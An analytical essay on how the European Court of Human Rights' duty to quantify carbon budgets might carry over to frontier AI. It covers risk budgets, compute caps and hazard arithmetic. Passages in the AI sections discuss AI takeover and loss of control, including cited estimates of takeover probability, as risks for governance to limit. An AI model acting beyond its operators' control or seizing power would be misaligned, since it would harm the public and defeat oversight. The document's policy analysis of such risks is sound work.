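# Quantified risk targets for frontier AI as an analogue of a carbon budget

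## What a carbon budget is and why a human rights court asked for one

A carbon budget is the total amount of carbon dioxide (CO2) that people can still emit while keeping global warming below a stated level with a stated probability. On 9 April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights, in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*, found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life by doing too little about climate change. One of its main reasons was that Switzerland had never set a numerical limit of this kind on its own emissions. The judgment concerns only greenhouse gases, but the Court was reasoning about how a state protects people from a grave danger that its ordinary laws handle badly. Some people think frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them) also poses such a danger.

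### The case against Switzerland

The Court sits in Strasbourg and hears complaints against the 46 states that have joined the European Convention on Human Rights. This complaint began in Switzerland in November 2016, when the association KlimaSeniorinnen and several of its members asked the federal government to cut emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by 2020, and by at least 50% by 2030. The association has more than 2,000 members, all women living in Switzerland, with an average age of 73. It based its case on heatwaves, which kill older people at a higher rate than the rest of the population. It argued that older women suffer most, and the government replied that men of the same age faced the same risk. One of the individual applicants, who was born in 1931 and died before the judgment, described collapsing on her balcony in the sun.

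The Swiss authorities refused to consider the request because they thought the women lacked standing, and two federal courts agreed. So no Swiss court examined whether the country's climate policy was good enough. In November 2020 the association and four of the women took the case to the European Court of Human Rights.

A Grand Chamber of 17 judges declared the four women's own complaints inadmissible because none of them had shown exposure to heat so intense that she needed individual protection. The association could sue on its members' behalf, however, and the Court found by 16 votes to 1 that Switzerland had violated Article 8 of the Convention, the right to respect for private and family life and the home. Article 8 does not mention the environment, but the Court had for decades applied it to pollution and noise that spoil people's lives at home. It now held that the article also gives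 individuals a right to effective protection by the state from serious harm that climate change does to their life, health, well-being and quality of life. It saw no need to decide whether Switzerland had also breached the right to life in Article 2. All 17 judges agreed that the Swiss courts had denied the association access to a court, which Article 6 guarantees.

Judge Tim Eicke cast the only vote against the Article 8 finding. He shared his colleagues' view of the danger and the urgency, but objected that they had created a new right with no basis in the Convention.

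Switzerland's CO2 Act required it to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 20% from their 1990 level by 2020, but from 2013 to 2020 emissions averaged only about 11% below that level. The Swiss government had noted in 2009 that rich countries needed cuts of 25 to 40% by 2020 to hold warming to between 2 and 2.4°C. Voters rejected a tougher law in June 2021, and parliament then passed a stopgap that ran out in 2024. In June 2023 voters approved a new Climate Act with a goal of net zero emissions by 2050 (as much greenhouse gas removed from the air as released into it), but its intermediate targets began only in 2031, which left no targets in law for 2025 to 2030.

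The Swiss government admitted that it had never determined a national carbon budget. It said that no established method existed for doing so, and that its policy came close to a budget approach anyway. The Court was not convinced that a state could have an effective framework "without quantifying, through a carbon budget or otherwise, national [greenhouse gas] emissions limitations". This duty to quantify first appears in paragraph 550(a) of the judgment, in a list of things the Court will check, and the Court applied it to Switzerland in paragraphs 569 to 573. Lawyers dispute how strict the duty is.

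The Court left the choice of measures to Switzerland and did not calculate a carbon budget for it or order it to adopt a particular one. The Committee of Ministers, through which European governments check that losing states comply, supervises the measures. Grand Chamber judgments are final, but compliance has been slow. According to *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*, a case summary by the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, the Committee found the implementation still insufficient and asked Switzerland for a further report in 2026.

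### Why CO2 can have a budget at all

Much of the CO2 people emit stays in the air for centuries, and each tonne adds to the ones before it, so global temperature rises in a nearly straight line with the total amount ever emitted. A lifetime total is not a useful measure for most other pollutants. Methane, for example, breaks down in the air within about a decade, so the warming it causes depends mostly on how much people are emitting now.

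The slope of that line makes the arithmetic possible. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for the world's governments, estimated it at 0.45°C of warming for every 1,000 gigatonnes (Gt, or billion tonnes) of CO2. The likely range was 0.27 to 0.63°C. People emitted about 2,390 Gt between 1850 and 2019, which at the central estimate implies about 1.1°C of warming from CO2 alone.

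Run the same relationship backwards and a temperature limit turns into a quantity of CO2. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, did this for a limit of 1.5°C above the temperature of the late nineteenth century, the more ambitious of the two goals in the 2015 Paris Agreement. In words, their method is:

remaining budget = (limit − warming so far − warming still to come from other gases) ÷ warming per tonne of CO2 − adjustments

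Human activity had warmed the planet by 1.24°C on average over the decade 2016 to 2025, and gases and particles other than CO2 will probably add another 0.10°C. Under a 1.5°C limit, that leaves 0.16°C for CO2. Each 1,000 Gt of CO2 causes 0.45°C of warming, so 0.16°C corresponds to about 360 Gt. The 1.24°C figure is for the middle of the decade, however, so the 213 Gt that people emitted between then and the end of 2025 must be subtracted, along with 7 Gt for effects such as thawing permafrost. After rounding, 130 Gt remained at the start of 2026 for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C.

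The world emits about 42 Gt a year, so this budget would last a little over three years. In November 2026 the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* put the remaining budget at 150 Gt, or less than four years of emissions at the current rate. That is 20 Gt more than the earlier figure, even though most of another year's emissions had been released in between. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either number. Forster and colleagues estimate that success or failure in cutting gases other than CO2 could move the budget by around 200 Gt in either direction.

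The budget also changes as the science improves. Between the IPCC's estimate for the start of 2020 and the one for the start of 2026, it fell by about 370 Gt. Emissions account for roughly 250 Gt of the drop. Most of the rest came from better modelling of aerosols, fine particles that cool the planet and will decline as the air gets cleaner. A state that had written its share of the 2020 budget into law and kept to it would therefore still have needed to revise the number. The Court partly anticipated this, since it expects states to keep their reduction targets up to date with the best available evidence.

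### The chance of failure inside the number

A carbon budget comes with a probability attached because nobody knows exactly how much warming each tonne of CO2 causes. Anyone who wants more confidence of staying within the warming limit has to plan for more warming per tonne, and so accept a smaller budget.

In 2021 the IPCC estimated that the world could emit 400 Gt of CO2 from the start of 2020 for a 67% chance of staying within 1.5°C, or 300 Gt for an 83% chance. The association divided these totals by population, which gave Switzerland about 0.11%. Its share was 0.44 Gt for a 67% chance and 0.33 Gt for an 83% chance, the figures in paragraph 569 of the judgment. If Switzerland cut its CO2 emissions by 34% by 2030 and by 75% by 2040, it would use up the larger amount by around 2034 and the smaller by around 2030.

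| Chance of staying within 1.5°C | Chance of exceeding it | World budget from 2020 | Swiss share, equal per head | Swiss share runs out | World budget from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 33% | 400 Gt | 0.44 Gt | about 2034 | 80 Gt |
| 83% | 17% | 300 Gt | 0.33 Gt | about 2030 | 30 Gt |

The last column comes from Forster and colleagues, and the 30 Gt in it is less than the world emits in a year.

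A government that adopts the 67% budget and keeps to it exactly, as part of a world that does the same, accepts a one-in-three chance that warming will pass 1.5°C anyway. With the 83% budget the chance is about one in six, but Switzerland's allowance is a quarter smaller and would run out four years sooner. Science can inform the choice between the budgets but can't settle it. The Court did not choose between them, since Switzerland's plans exceeded both. It concluded from the figures that Switzerland was allowing itself more emissions than even an equal share per head would give it.

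"Failure" here means only crossing a temperature line, so a one-in-three chance of exceeding 1.5°C is very different from a one-in-three chance of disaster. Harm is a matter of degree on both sides of that line. People already die of heat at today's temperatures, and more will die at 1.6°C than at 1.5°C.

The percentages also cover only some of the uncertainty. They account for uncertainty about how strongly temperature responds to CO2, but only partly for other uncertainties. In its notes to the 2021 budgets, the IPCC listed further uncertainties, including ±420 Gt for what the climate does after emissions reach net zero, which is more than the whole 67% budget. When Forster and colleagues allowed for more of these uncertainties together, some of the budgets for low temperature limits at high confidence came out negative, which would mean that the world has already exceeded them. A carbon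 budget rests on a well-measured physical relationship and is a good number by the standards of risk regulation, but it is still uncertain.

### Why an end date does not fix the total

Switzerland had a headline target of net zero by 2050, as do many other countries. That date alone doesn't determine how much warming occurs, because warming depends on everything emitted before then.

An imaginary country emits 40 million tonnes of CO2 a year at the start of 2026 and reaches zero at the end of 2050. If its emissions fall in a straight line, it emits 500 million tonnes in total. If it changes nothing until the end of 2040 and then cuts steadily to zero over the next ten years, it emits 800 million. If it halves its emissions over the first five years and then cuts the rest steadily, it emits 350 million. Its government could truthfully announce net zero by 2050 on any of these paths, but the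 slowest would cause more than twice as much warming as the fastest.

If global emissions fell in a straight line from 42 Gt a year to zero over the same 25 years, they would total 525 Gt. That is about four times the 130 Gt that Forster and colleagues found was left for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

The Swiss government had relied on a 2012 policy brief to explain why it had no budget, so the association commissioned experts to apply the brief's method to up-to-date global figures. They found that Switzerland had 381 million tonnes left from the start of 2022 (counting all greenhouse gases, converted to their CO2 equivalent), that its current and planned targets would exhaust this between 2030 and 2033, and that it would need to reach net zero by 2040. By their calculation, Switzerland's plans would use 0.21% of the remaining global budget, nearly double its share of the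 world's population. None of this is visible from a target of "net zero by 2050" until someone adds up the emissions, which largely explains why the Court asked for a total, or an equivalent way of quantifying future emissions, in addition to a date, along with intermediate targets that could plausibly lead there.

### Risk, catastrophe and the numbers a state could set for AI

A state can therefore start from a temperature limit, choose a probability of staying within it, and calculate an amount of emissions that it can share out and check against its records. Whether anything similar is possible for frontier AI depends first on what could be limited.

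A risk figure means little unless it gives the probability of a harm, its severity and the period it covers. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000 people and a one-in-a-million chance each year of one that kills a million both average one death a year, but few people would regard them as the same. The period matters as much, because a 1% chance of disaster each year grows to about 40% over fifty years if the years are independent.

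A catastrophe is an event that causes mass deaths or comparable damage. People who write about AI use the word for anything from an accident with 50 deaths to human extinction, so a limit on "the probability of catastrophe" has no definite meaning until its author says how severe an event it covers. The usual worries are that someone will use a model to help make, say, a biological weapon, or that an AI system will act in ways its operators can't stop.

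A state could set a quantified limit on AI risk in three ways. It could set a maximum probability of catastrophe, such as a small yearly chance of an AI accident or attack that kills more than a given number of people. It could set a compute threshold, an amount of computation, counted in arithmetical operations (FLOP), above which a developer training a model faces special duties or a ban. Or it could set a capability limit, a level of measured or judged ability, such as skill at finding security holes in software, beyond which a developer must add safeguards or may not release the model. The maximum probability is the only one of these expressed as a risk. Compute and capabilities are easier to measure, but limiting them protects people only as far as they track the danger.

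No court is known to have ruled on whether human rights law requires any of these kinds of numbers. It is unclear whether the reasoning in KlimaSeniorinnen could oblige a state to set one for frontier AI, or whether anyone can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe well enough for such a number to work as a limit.

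## What the duty to quantify demands of a state

Whether the Swiss judgment could apply beyond climate change depends on what the Court required of Switzerland. A government that has not tried to put a total on its future emissions is probably in breach. It is much less clear whether that total must also be small enough, and who would decide what is small enough.

### The wording

The European Court of Human Rights derived the duty to quantify from a state's general obligation to protect people under Article 8. Each state must adopt and apply rules capable of limiting the effects of climate change. The rules have to cut emissions substantially and progressively and, in principle, reach net zero within about three decades. To make that feasible, and to avoid leaving most of the work to future generations, the state also needs intermediate targets in binding national law.

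In paragraph 550 the Court turned this into a list. It will ask whether the national authorities have had "due regard to the need to":

- (a) adopt general measures that specify a timeline for carbon neutrality and the "overall remaining carbon budget" for the same period, or "another equivalent method of quantification of future GHG emissions" (GHG means greenhouse gas), in line with the overarching goal of national and/or global climate commitments;
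- (b) set intermediate targets and pathways, by sector or some other method, that can in principle meet the overall goal in time;
- (c) provide evidence that they have met the targets or are on the way to meeting them;
- (d) keep the targets up to date, with due diligence and on the best available evidence;
- (e) act in good time, appropriately and consistently, when making and carrying out the law.

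Item (a) is the duty to quantify in the strict sense, but a state that ignored it would struggle with the next three items. Without a total, nobody can tell whether a target for 2030 is a sensible step towards one. The Court didn't explain what counts as "equivalent" to a carbon budget. A schedule of yearly ceilings running to 2050 presumably would count, since anyone can add the ceilings up, but an end date alone would not.

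Under paragraph 551, the Court's assessment will be "of an overall nature", so a shortcoming on one item in the list does not necessarily put a state in breach. But the Court appears to treat a missing number as more serious than other shortcomings. In paragraph 570 it doubted that an effective framework could exist without quantification, and in paragraph 572 it had "difficulty accepting" that a state could comply in the absence of any domestic measure "attempting to quantify" its remaining budget.

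These passages are consistent if the Court would excuse a poor number more readily than no number. The Swiss case doesn't settle this, because the Court held that Switzerland's failures together were enough for a violation and never decided whether the missing total would have been enough by itself.

### "No established method"

Switzerland argued that no established method existed. It also pointed to internal assessments from 2020 and to its nationally determined contribution (NDC), the pledge each country makes under the Paris Agreement.

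The Court rejected this in paragraphs 570 and 571. It noted that the IPCC stresses the importance of carbon budgets, and thought that a country's pledge could hardly make up for the lack of one. (A country writes its own pledge, so the pledge can't show whether the country is promising enough.) It added that European Union climate law provides for indicative budgets. It also found the reasoning of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court convincing. In *Neubauer* (2021), that court had rejected the same defence, that nobody could determine a national budget. The German judges relied partly on the principle in the UN climate treaties that countries have common but differentiated responsibilities. The Strasbourg judges held that this principle requires each state to act on the basis of equity and its own capabilities.

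Both courts reasoned that disagreement among experts does not excuse a state from choosing a method, and neither found that experts agree on one. This answers the Swiss defence well because the disagreement is mostly about fairness. Scientists can estimate how much CO2 the world can still emit, but further research will not settle how much of it belongs to Switzerland, so a government that waits for an established method will wait forever. The answer would be weaker if nobody could estimate the world total.

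*Neubauer* also shows one way judges can use a number they don't fully trust. The German court used an estimate from the government's expert environmental advisers, who put Germany's remaining budget at 6.7 Gt of CO2 from 2020. The climate law's targets would have let Germany use most of that by 2030. The court considered the estimate too uncertain to justify striking down the 2030 target. But it held the law partly unconstitutional because the law set no adequate path after 2030 and so left younger people facing drastic cuts later.

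According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Watch this space*, a commentary on how Switzerland is carrying out the judgment against it, the government still disputed in its action report that Article 8 requires a national carbon budget, even though it produced a figure for one.

### What a state will emit and what it may emit

The Swiss figure was about 660 million tonnes for 2020 to 2050, and the country's own targets give almost exactly the same total. Emissions in 2020 were 19% below their 1990 level, and the targets imply averages of 35%, 64% and 89% below that level over the next three decades. Total emissions for the whole period would then be about twelve times the 1990 level of roughly 55 million tonnes, or about 660 million tonnes.

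So the figure projects what Switzerland will emit if its plans work, whereas a carbon budget would limit what it may emit. According to KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz's *Fourth communication in accordance with Rule 9* (2026), a submission to the Committee of Ministers, the projection shows how much of the remaining global budget Switzerland intends to claim, while a budget would show how much it is entitled to.

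According to *Statement on the Approach Used by Switzerland* (2025), an annex to the association's submissions, the government did not start from a global budget or pathway tied to a temperature limit and a probability of meeting it. The government also did not explain in which year the sharing-out should begin, and it applied no rule for allocating a share to Switzerland.

These omissions matter because a projection of the state's own targets can't show that the targets are too weak. If parliament relaxed the 2040 target, the projection would rise, and the state would still have quantified its emissions correctly. A budget would stay the same and reveal the overshoot. Subtracting 2020 and 2021 emissions from the government's figure leaves about 570 million tonnes, about 50% more than the 381 million that the association's experts had allowed from the start of 2022.

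The figure is doubtful even as a forecast. In October 2025 Reto Burkard, head of the climate division at the Federal Office for the Environment, told a conference in Bern that Switzerland would miss its 2030 targets "massively". Switzerland had planned to get a third of its reductions, 34 million tonnes, from projects it pays for abroad. Two such projects, in Thailand and Ghana, had by then yielded certificates for 13,649 tonnes, or 0.04% of that amount.

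### Does the number have to be a fair one?

Lawyers who read the duty as procedural would say that Switzerland has now met it, at least for item (a). The legal scholars Marko Milanović, Chris Hilson and Ole Pedersen broadly read the judgment this way. On their reading, the state has to produce a total by some reasonable method, base its targets on it, be open about it and keep it up to date. Judges check that the authorities did this and largely leave the size of the total to them.

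Much of the wording supports them. The Court asks for "due regard" to a need, which is a standard for how authorities decide. It accepts equivalents to a carbon budget, and in paragraph 572 it places the methods behind climate policy within the state's wide margin of appreciation, the freedom of choice that the Court allows governments. Item (a) refers to national "and/or" global commitments, so a state could argue that its own net zero goal is a sufficient benchmark. In paragraph 547 the Court held that the aims of the Paris Agreement can't by themselves be the test of a state's compliance, because each country has to define its own path. In paragraph 557 it declined to settle the parties' dispute over studies that found Swiss policy deficient.

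Others, including the scholars Gerd Winter and Christina Eckes and several national human rights institutions, read the duty as substantive. They hold that a state's total must reflect a fair share of what the world can still emit, and that its targets must fit within that total. In *Rule 9.2 Communication from NGOs* (2025), campaign groups made this argument to the Committee of Ministers by combining a passage that requires states to quantify their emissions limits with one that requires them to do so on the basis of equity and their own capabilities. Some also derive specific figures from the judgment. Before it published *The EU’s Proposed 2040 Climate Target is Illegal* (2025), the University of Amsterdam's climate litigation site carried a post arguing that *KlimaSeniorinnen* obliges the European Union to cut its domestic emissions by at least 90% by 2040.

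The substantive reading also has good support in the text. The Court spoke of a "remaining" budget, which implies a larger total, and it asked for emissions "limitations", which a forecast alone would not provide. It gave states less freedom in setting climate aims than in choosing the means, and it said that their measures must aim to prevent warming that would seriously and irreversibly harm human rights. It also compared the Swiss path with an equal share of the world budget per head, and remarked that Switzerland was allowing itself more than "even" that. The comparison would have had no purpose if the size of the total were outside the Court's review.

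Each reading leaves something unexplained. If the duty were purely procedural, a state could comply with item (a) by carefully adding up the emissions from a weak policy, although the Court could still object that the cuts were not substantial. If the duty were fully substantive, the Court would probably have given some guidance on calculating a fair share, but it gave almost none. The word "even" may indicate a position in between. A court could set a loose limit on a state's total by ruling against any state that exceeds its share under every defensible way of dividing the world's budget, without choosing among them.

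### The Committee of Ministers on the Swiss figure

The Committee of Ministers was the first body to apply the duty to an actual figure. In its March 2025 decision, it noted with interest the evaluation of a first carbon budget and asked Switzerland to demonstrate that its method relied on a quantification, "through a carbon budget or otherwise". It seemed satisfied on this point in its September 2025 decision, which noted that Switzerland, "by a method of its choice, has quantified" the future emissions corresponding to its measures and timetable. Such a figure can fairly be called a projection, and the Committee did not object to it.

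The September decision doesn't discuss how to calculate a national budget. According to KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz, which read the decision together with notes from the Committee's secretariat, the Committee thought the issues were too complex for it to settle the question. It invited Switzerland to consider setting up an independent national body to monitor climate policy and make recommendations to the political authorities. Such a body could have examined how to calculate the budget.

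On 30 September 2026 the Swiss government told the Committee that it would not create an independent climate council. Boillet and Blattner (2026), in *Death by a Thousand Cuts*, describe the refusal as part of a pattern of resistance that began when the Court delivered the judgment.

The Committee reviewed the case for a third time and published its decision on 4 December 2026. It saw a risk that Switzerland would miss its 2030 target and asked the authorities to explain how they would reach it, as Südostschweiz's *Europarat verlangt von der Schweiz mehr Einsatz beim Klimaschutz* reported. It welcomed an outside expert review that Switzerland had commissioned. But because the government plans to strengthen its existing instruments rather than create a new body, the Committee asked how the monitoring would work. It kept the case open and will return to it by December 2027, according to Blick's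 *«Aînées pour le climat»* (2026). In Greenpeace Schweiz's *KlimaSeniorinnen-Urteil* (2026), a joint statement with the association, the campaigners complained that they had already shown how to calculate a fair budget for 1.5°C. The demands reported in the press concerned delivery and monitoring, not the size of the Swiss total.

The Committee's practice is the best evidence for the procedural reading, but it isn't conclusive. Any of the governments on the Committee could face a similar case themselves, and the Court can still take a stricter view in the next case about a national total that looks too large.

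### From national totals to single oil fields

The Court returned to quantification on 28 October 2025 in *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway*. Environmental organisations and others complained that Norway had granted oil and gas exploration licences in 2016 without properly assessing the effect on the climate. The Court unanimously found no violation of Article 8. It saw no sign of a structural problem in Norway's system, which required the full assessment only before production could start. People affected by climate change could still challenge a project's authorisation at that point. The Court also rejected the claims about discrimination, climate anxiety and Indigenous rights (Heri and Jamali, 2025, *Fossil Fuel Litigation Goes to Strasbourg*).

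Norway won, but the Court set out what a proper assessment of a petroleum project must contain. According to Linklaters' *European Court of Human Rights rules on climate procedural obligations*, the assessment must "at a minimum" quantify the expected emissions, including those from burning the fuel at home and abroad. The Court cited paragraph 550 of *KlimaSeniorinnen* for this. The authorities must also consider whether the activity is compatible with their legal obligations. They must do all of this in good faith, using the best available science, before the state authorises a potentially dangerous activity.

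The judgment extended quantification from a country's total emissions to individual decisions, but as a procedural duty. A state must count the emissions and consider the result before giving approval. The Court's summary, *Judgment concerning Norway* (2025), places the case under the "procedural aspect" of the obligation to protect people. The law firm BAHR notes in *The ECHR's judgment in the case of Greenpeace Nordic* that the Court distinguished *KlimaSeniorinnen*, which suggests that the judges did not regard the Swiss case as being about procedure alone.

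Norway's Borgarting Court of Appeal then went further in a case about the development plans for three oil and gas fields, Breidablikk, Yggdrasil and Tyrving. It applied *Greenpeace Nordic* and an advisory opinion from the EFTA Court, which interprets European Economic Area law for Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. According to Svendsen and Johansen (2026), the Norwegian court found the approvals defective because the state had not adequately assessed the emissions from burning the fuel, the cumulative effects on the climate, or whether the projects were compatible with remaining carbon budgets.

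The last of these makes sense only if the budget is a limit on emissions. If it were a projection of what the state plans to emit, the government could make any new field compatible by adding it to the plan. However, the appeal court was applying the European Union's directive on environmental impact assessment, so its ruling is only indirect evidence of what Article 8 requires.

### The least and the most that the duty contains

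The table sets out the narrowest and the widest duty that the text and its later use can reasonably support.

| Element | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| The total | A sum of the state's expected emissions up to net zero, by a method it chooses | A share of the world's remaining budget for 1.5°C, with a stated probability |
| Where it comes from | The state's own targets | A temperature limit, a starting year and a sharing rule that the state explains and defends |
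| Targets | A net zero date and intermediate targets in binding law | The same, tightened until the emissions they allow fit within the total |
| Publicity | Public access to the information and studies behind the policy | Publication of the whole calculation |
| Checking | Evidence of progress, and updates as the science changes | The same, with an independent body to review both the targets and the calculation |

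The minimum is what the Committee of Ministers has enforced so far. A state falls below it if it produces no figure because experts disagree about the method. The independent body belongs in the right-hand column only as an argument campaigners can make, because the Committee has only invited Switzerland to consider one.

Even under the maximum, the Court would not set the state's total. The government would still choose the probability of staying within the limit and the rule for dividing the world's budget, and judges would ask whether it could justify those choices. Unlike under the minimum, however, the total could be found too high.

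## Which parts of a carbon budget have a counterpart in AI

A carbon budget connects a harm people want to avoid to a quantity a government can count, through a series of steps. The table lists the steps for CO2 and their possible counterparts for frontier AI.

| Step | For CO2 | For frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to avoid | Heat deaths, floods and other effects of warming | Mass deaths, or people losing control of AI for good |
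| Limit | 1.5°C of warming | No agreed counterpart |
| Accepted chance of failure | 17%, 33% or 50% | Any figure a state chooses, such as 1% over fifty years |
| Conversion from something measurable to harm | About 0.45°C for every 1,000 Gt | Missing |
| Total | 130 Gt from 2026 for an even chance | A risk budget |
| Shares | Equal per head, or another rule | By country, developer or model |
| Yearly path | Falling emissions | A yearly risk limit, or a schedule for computing power |
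| Measurement | Records of fuel burned | Computing power and test scores, or assessors' estimates of risk |

Most of the right-hand column consists of choices that a government could make now. It could announce that it will accept a 1% chance of catastrophe over fifty years, just as it could announce a limit of 1.5°C. But the conversion requires finding out how much a given model, or a given amount of computing power, adds to the probability of a catastrophe. Until someone does, a government can limit computing power and name a probability it will accept, but it can't tell whether the limit keeps the risk below that probability.

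### Two proposals from opposite ends

The most explicit AI counterpart of a temperature target is in Nardo (2023). *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* proposed that from 2020 to 2050 the computation used in the largest training runs should grow by no more than 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) a year, which is 58%. When it was published, that computation was growing by about 0.5 OOMs a year, or more than threefold. Under Nardo's table of yearly limits, OpenAI would have had to hold back GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, until March 2029.

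Nardo admired the 2°C target because it gave people who disagreed about policy a single number to work towards. He deliberately gave no justification for 0.2 so that people with different reasons could support it. This may help build a coalition, but it also means that nobody can say how much danger the schedule allows, or whether 0.3 would be too much. The proposal has a yearly path and a quantity to measure, but it doesn't specify a harm, a probability, or a conversion between the quantity and the harm.

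Others have called for a limit but left negotiators to set the number. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments to agree on clear and verifiable lines that AI must not cross. The Centre for Future Generations wanted the 2025 AI summit in Paris to start setting international risk thresholds. Palacio (2026), in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, called for international governance, verification and shared oversight.

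The nearest thing to a budget that starts from harm is in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposes American regulation to limit the risk of an irreversible AI takeover. In the group's example, AI would need 18 months at full speed to go from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of takeover along the way. The group thinks regulation could cut that chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Spread over three companies, this comes to a risk of roughly 1% a month each. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk, and the government would enforce the limit.

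The 40% figure is what the group thinks the United States could achieve alone, and the group calls the resulting threshold "enormously high". So the figure is closer to the Swiss government's projection of its own emissions than to a budget based on what people should tolerate.

A monthly ceiling also leaves total risk open unless someone sets the number of months, much as a net zero date leaves total emissions open. Three companies that each run a 1% risk of takeover a month reach a combined 40% after about 17 months. The group thinks pacing could add a year or so, which might extend the period to 30 months, and at the same monthly rate the combined risk would then be about 60%.

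### The missing conversion

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows what a conversion might look like. He builds a model around the AI Futures Project's example, with the same kind of catastrophe. In words, its central equation is:

monthly hazard = (danger of running the current model + danger per step forward × speed of advance) × the fraction of danger that safety research has not yet removed

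A hazard is the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Hazards add up over time, so a hazard of 0.01 a month gives about an 11% chance over a year. In Gan's scenario, the ceiling is roughly 5% a month for all three companies together. The strongest model would be about 57 times too dangerous for that ceiling, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times.

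Whether it can do so in time depends on how much danger a month of research removes. Gan uses 8.3%, which he worked out backwards from the AI Futures Project's guess that regulation would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, so his equation reproduces their guess. He acknowledges this and notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. If the true figure is less than 57% of his, no way of dividing up the computing power can keep to the ceiling without delaying development by more than a year.

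The IPCC's estimate of the warming per tonne of CO2 is uncertain too, but climate scientists can check it against a long record of emissions and temperatures. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found little research that quantifies frontier AI risk, and noted that there are no relevant historical data for loss of control.

Converting a risk target into requirements for developers may be easier for narrower harms. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) gives an invented example. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the developer must keep its security at a set level so that the chance of causing more than $500 million of damage stays below 1% a year. People could check parts of this conversion against experience. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, point out that cybersecurity already has a baseline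 of reported incidents, and that minor AI-enabled attacks will probably come before major ones.

### A risk budget and its arithmetic

A risk budget is a maximum cumulative probability of catastrophe over a long period, and a state can divide it among years, developers or decisions. Suppose a state will accept at most a 1% chance, over fifty years, of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a million people. If every year carries the same independent risk *p*, then 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰ must equal 0.01, so *p* is about 0.02% a year, or 1 in 5,000.

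A hazard of 0.1% a year sounds small, but it would spend this budget in ten years, and over the full fifty years it would give a chance of almost 5%. One company running a 1% risk of takeover each month would spend the whole budget in its first month. (What probability a state ought to accept is a separate matter, and 1% is only an example.)

*Risk Contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong from around 2016, proposed permits for existential risk that people could trade like CO2 permits. Anyone who wanted to run an experiment that might destroy the world would first have to buy enough permits. In the comments, the post's author suggested giving each person alive a risk allowance of 10⁻¹⁵. For the 7.4 billion people alive in 2016, that makes a world total of about 1 in 135,000. The budget that the KlimaSeniorinnen association calculated for Switzerland was also based on equal shares per person.

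A commenter objected that nobody can measure such tiny probabilities, and the author replied that an upper bound would be enough. Another objection was that risks compound, so subtracting them from a budget gives the wrong total. Seven rounds of Russian roulette with a six-chambered revolver would use seven sixths of a player's budget, yet the player has a 28% chance of surviving. The error is small when the risks are small. Ten yearly risks of 0.1% add up to 1%, and the exact answer is 0.996%.

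The commenter's best point was that a risk budget refills, because a player who survives one round has their whole future ahead of them again. CO2 stays in the air, so a government that inherits a half-used carbon budget has to deal with what earlier governments emitted. If the world has come through unharmed, only its predecessor's promise stops a government from replacing a half-used risk budget with a new one of 1%. If governments did this every ten years and used the full amount each time, people at the start would face a risk of nearly 5% over the fifty years instead of the 1% they were promised. A risk budget therefore protects people only if governments keep counting past risks that did no harm. A yearly limit is probably easier to keep, because it doesn't require governments to count the risks their predecessors took.

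### One-off and standing risks

Some risks come from a single step, such as training a model stronger than any before it, or releasing that model. Something nobody foresaw may go wrong, but that particular danger passes once the step is over. Gan calls this step hazard and distinguishes it from state hazard, which lasts as long as a model of a given capability is in use. He takes the distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

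The clearest standing risk comes from a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it work. A company can quickly withdraw a model that people reach only through its servers, but according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it can't effectively withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. If a published model adds 0.02% a year to the chance of a catastrophe, it uses up a fifty-year budget of 1% by itself. Releasing the weights commits a state to decades of risk, much as building a coal power station commits it to decades of emissions.

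Standing risk therefore accumulates rather like CO2. But unlike the warming from a tonne of CO2, the danger from a published model depends on what people invent later. Caputo and colleagues warn that new tools and techniques can make an old model more capable after its release, and that a skilled new group of attackers can appear. Better defences could also make the model less dangerous. A state would have to keep re-estimating the risk from every model in circulation, including those whose developers have gone out of business.

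The distinction between step and state hazard also changes what delay achieves. Slowing down leaves the step hazard of reaching a given capability unchanged and adds months of state hazard, so it lowers the total only if people use the time to make later models safer. In Gan's scenario, a pause with the usual amount of safety research is worthwhile early on, but after about month 16 of 18 it raises the total risk because the model already in use is so dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, make a related argument about technology in general. Faster progress shortens the time a society spends at each dangerous level, and may therefore lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. With CO2, by contrast, waiting a month to emit a tonne never makes the planet warmer.

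An AI limit would need one number for the risk from each new step and another for the yearly risk from AI already in the world. The two aren't interchangeable. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner weighing growth against extinction would accept an immediate one-off extinction risk only if it were below 0.28%. The same planner would accept up to a 1.2% chance of building AI that people can't correct and that could cause extinction fifty years later, on top of an immediate risk of 0.003%.

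### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Regulators and developers often ask about a new model's marginal risk, meaning how much risk it adds compared with some baseline. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), policymakers should centre their decisions on whether models create risks beyond those that society already accepts from earlier technologies such as search engines. This question makes sense for a single release, because blocking a model protects hardly anyone if it offers an attacker only what is already cheap and easy to get elsewhere.

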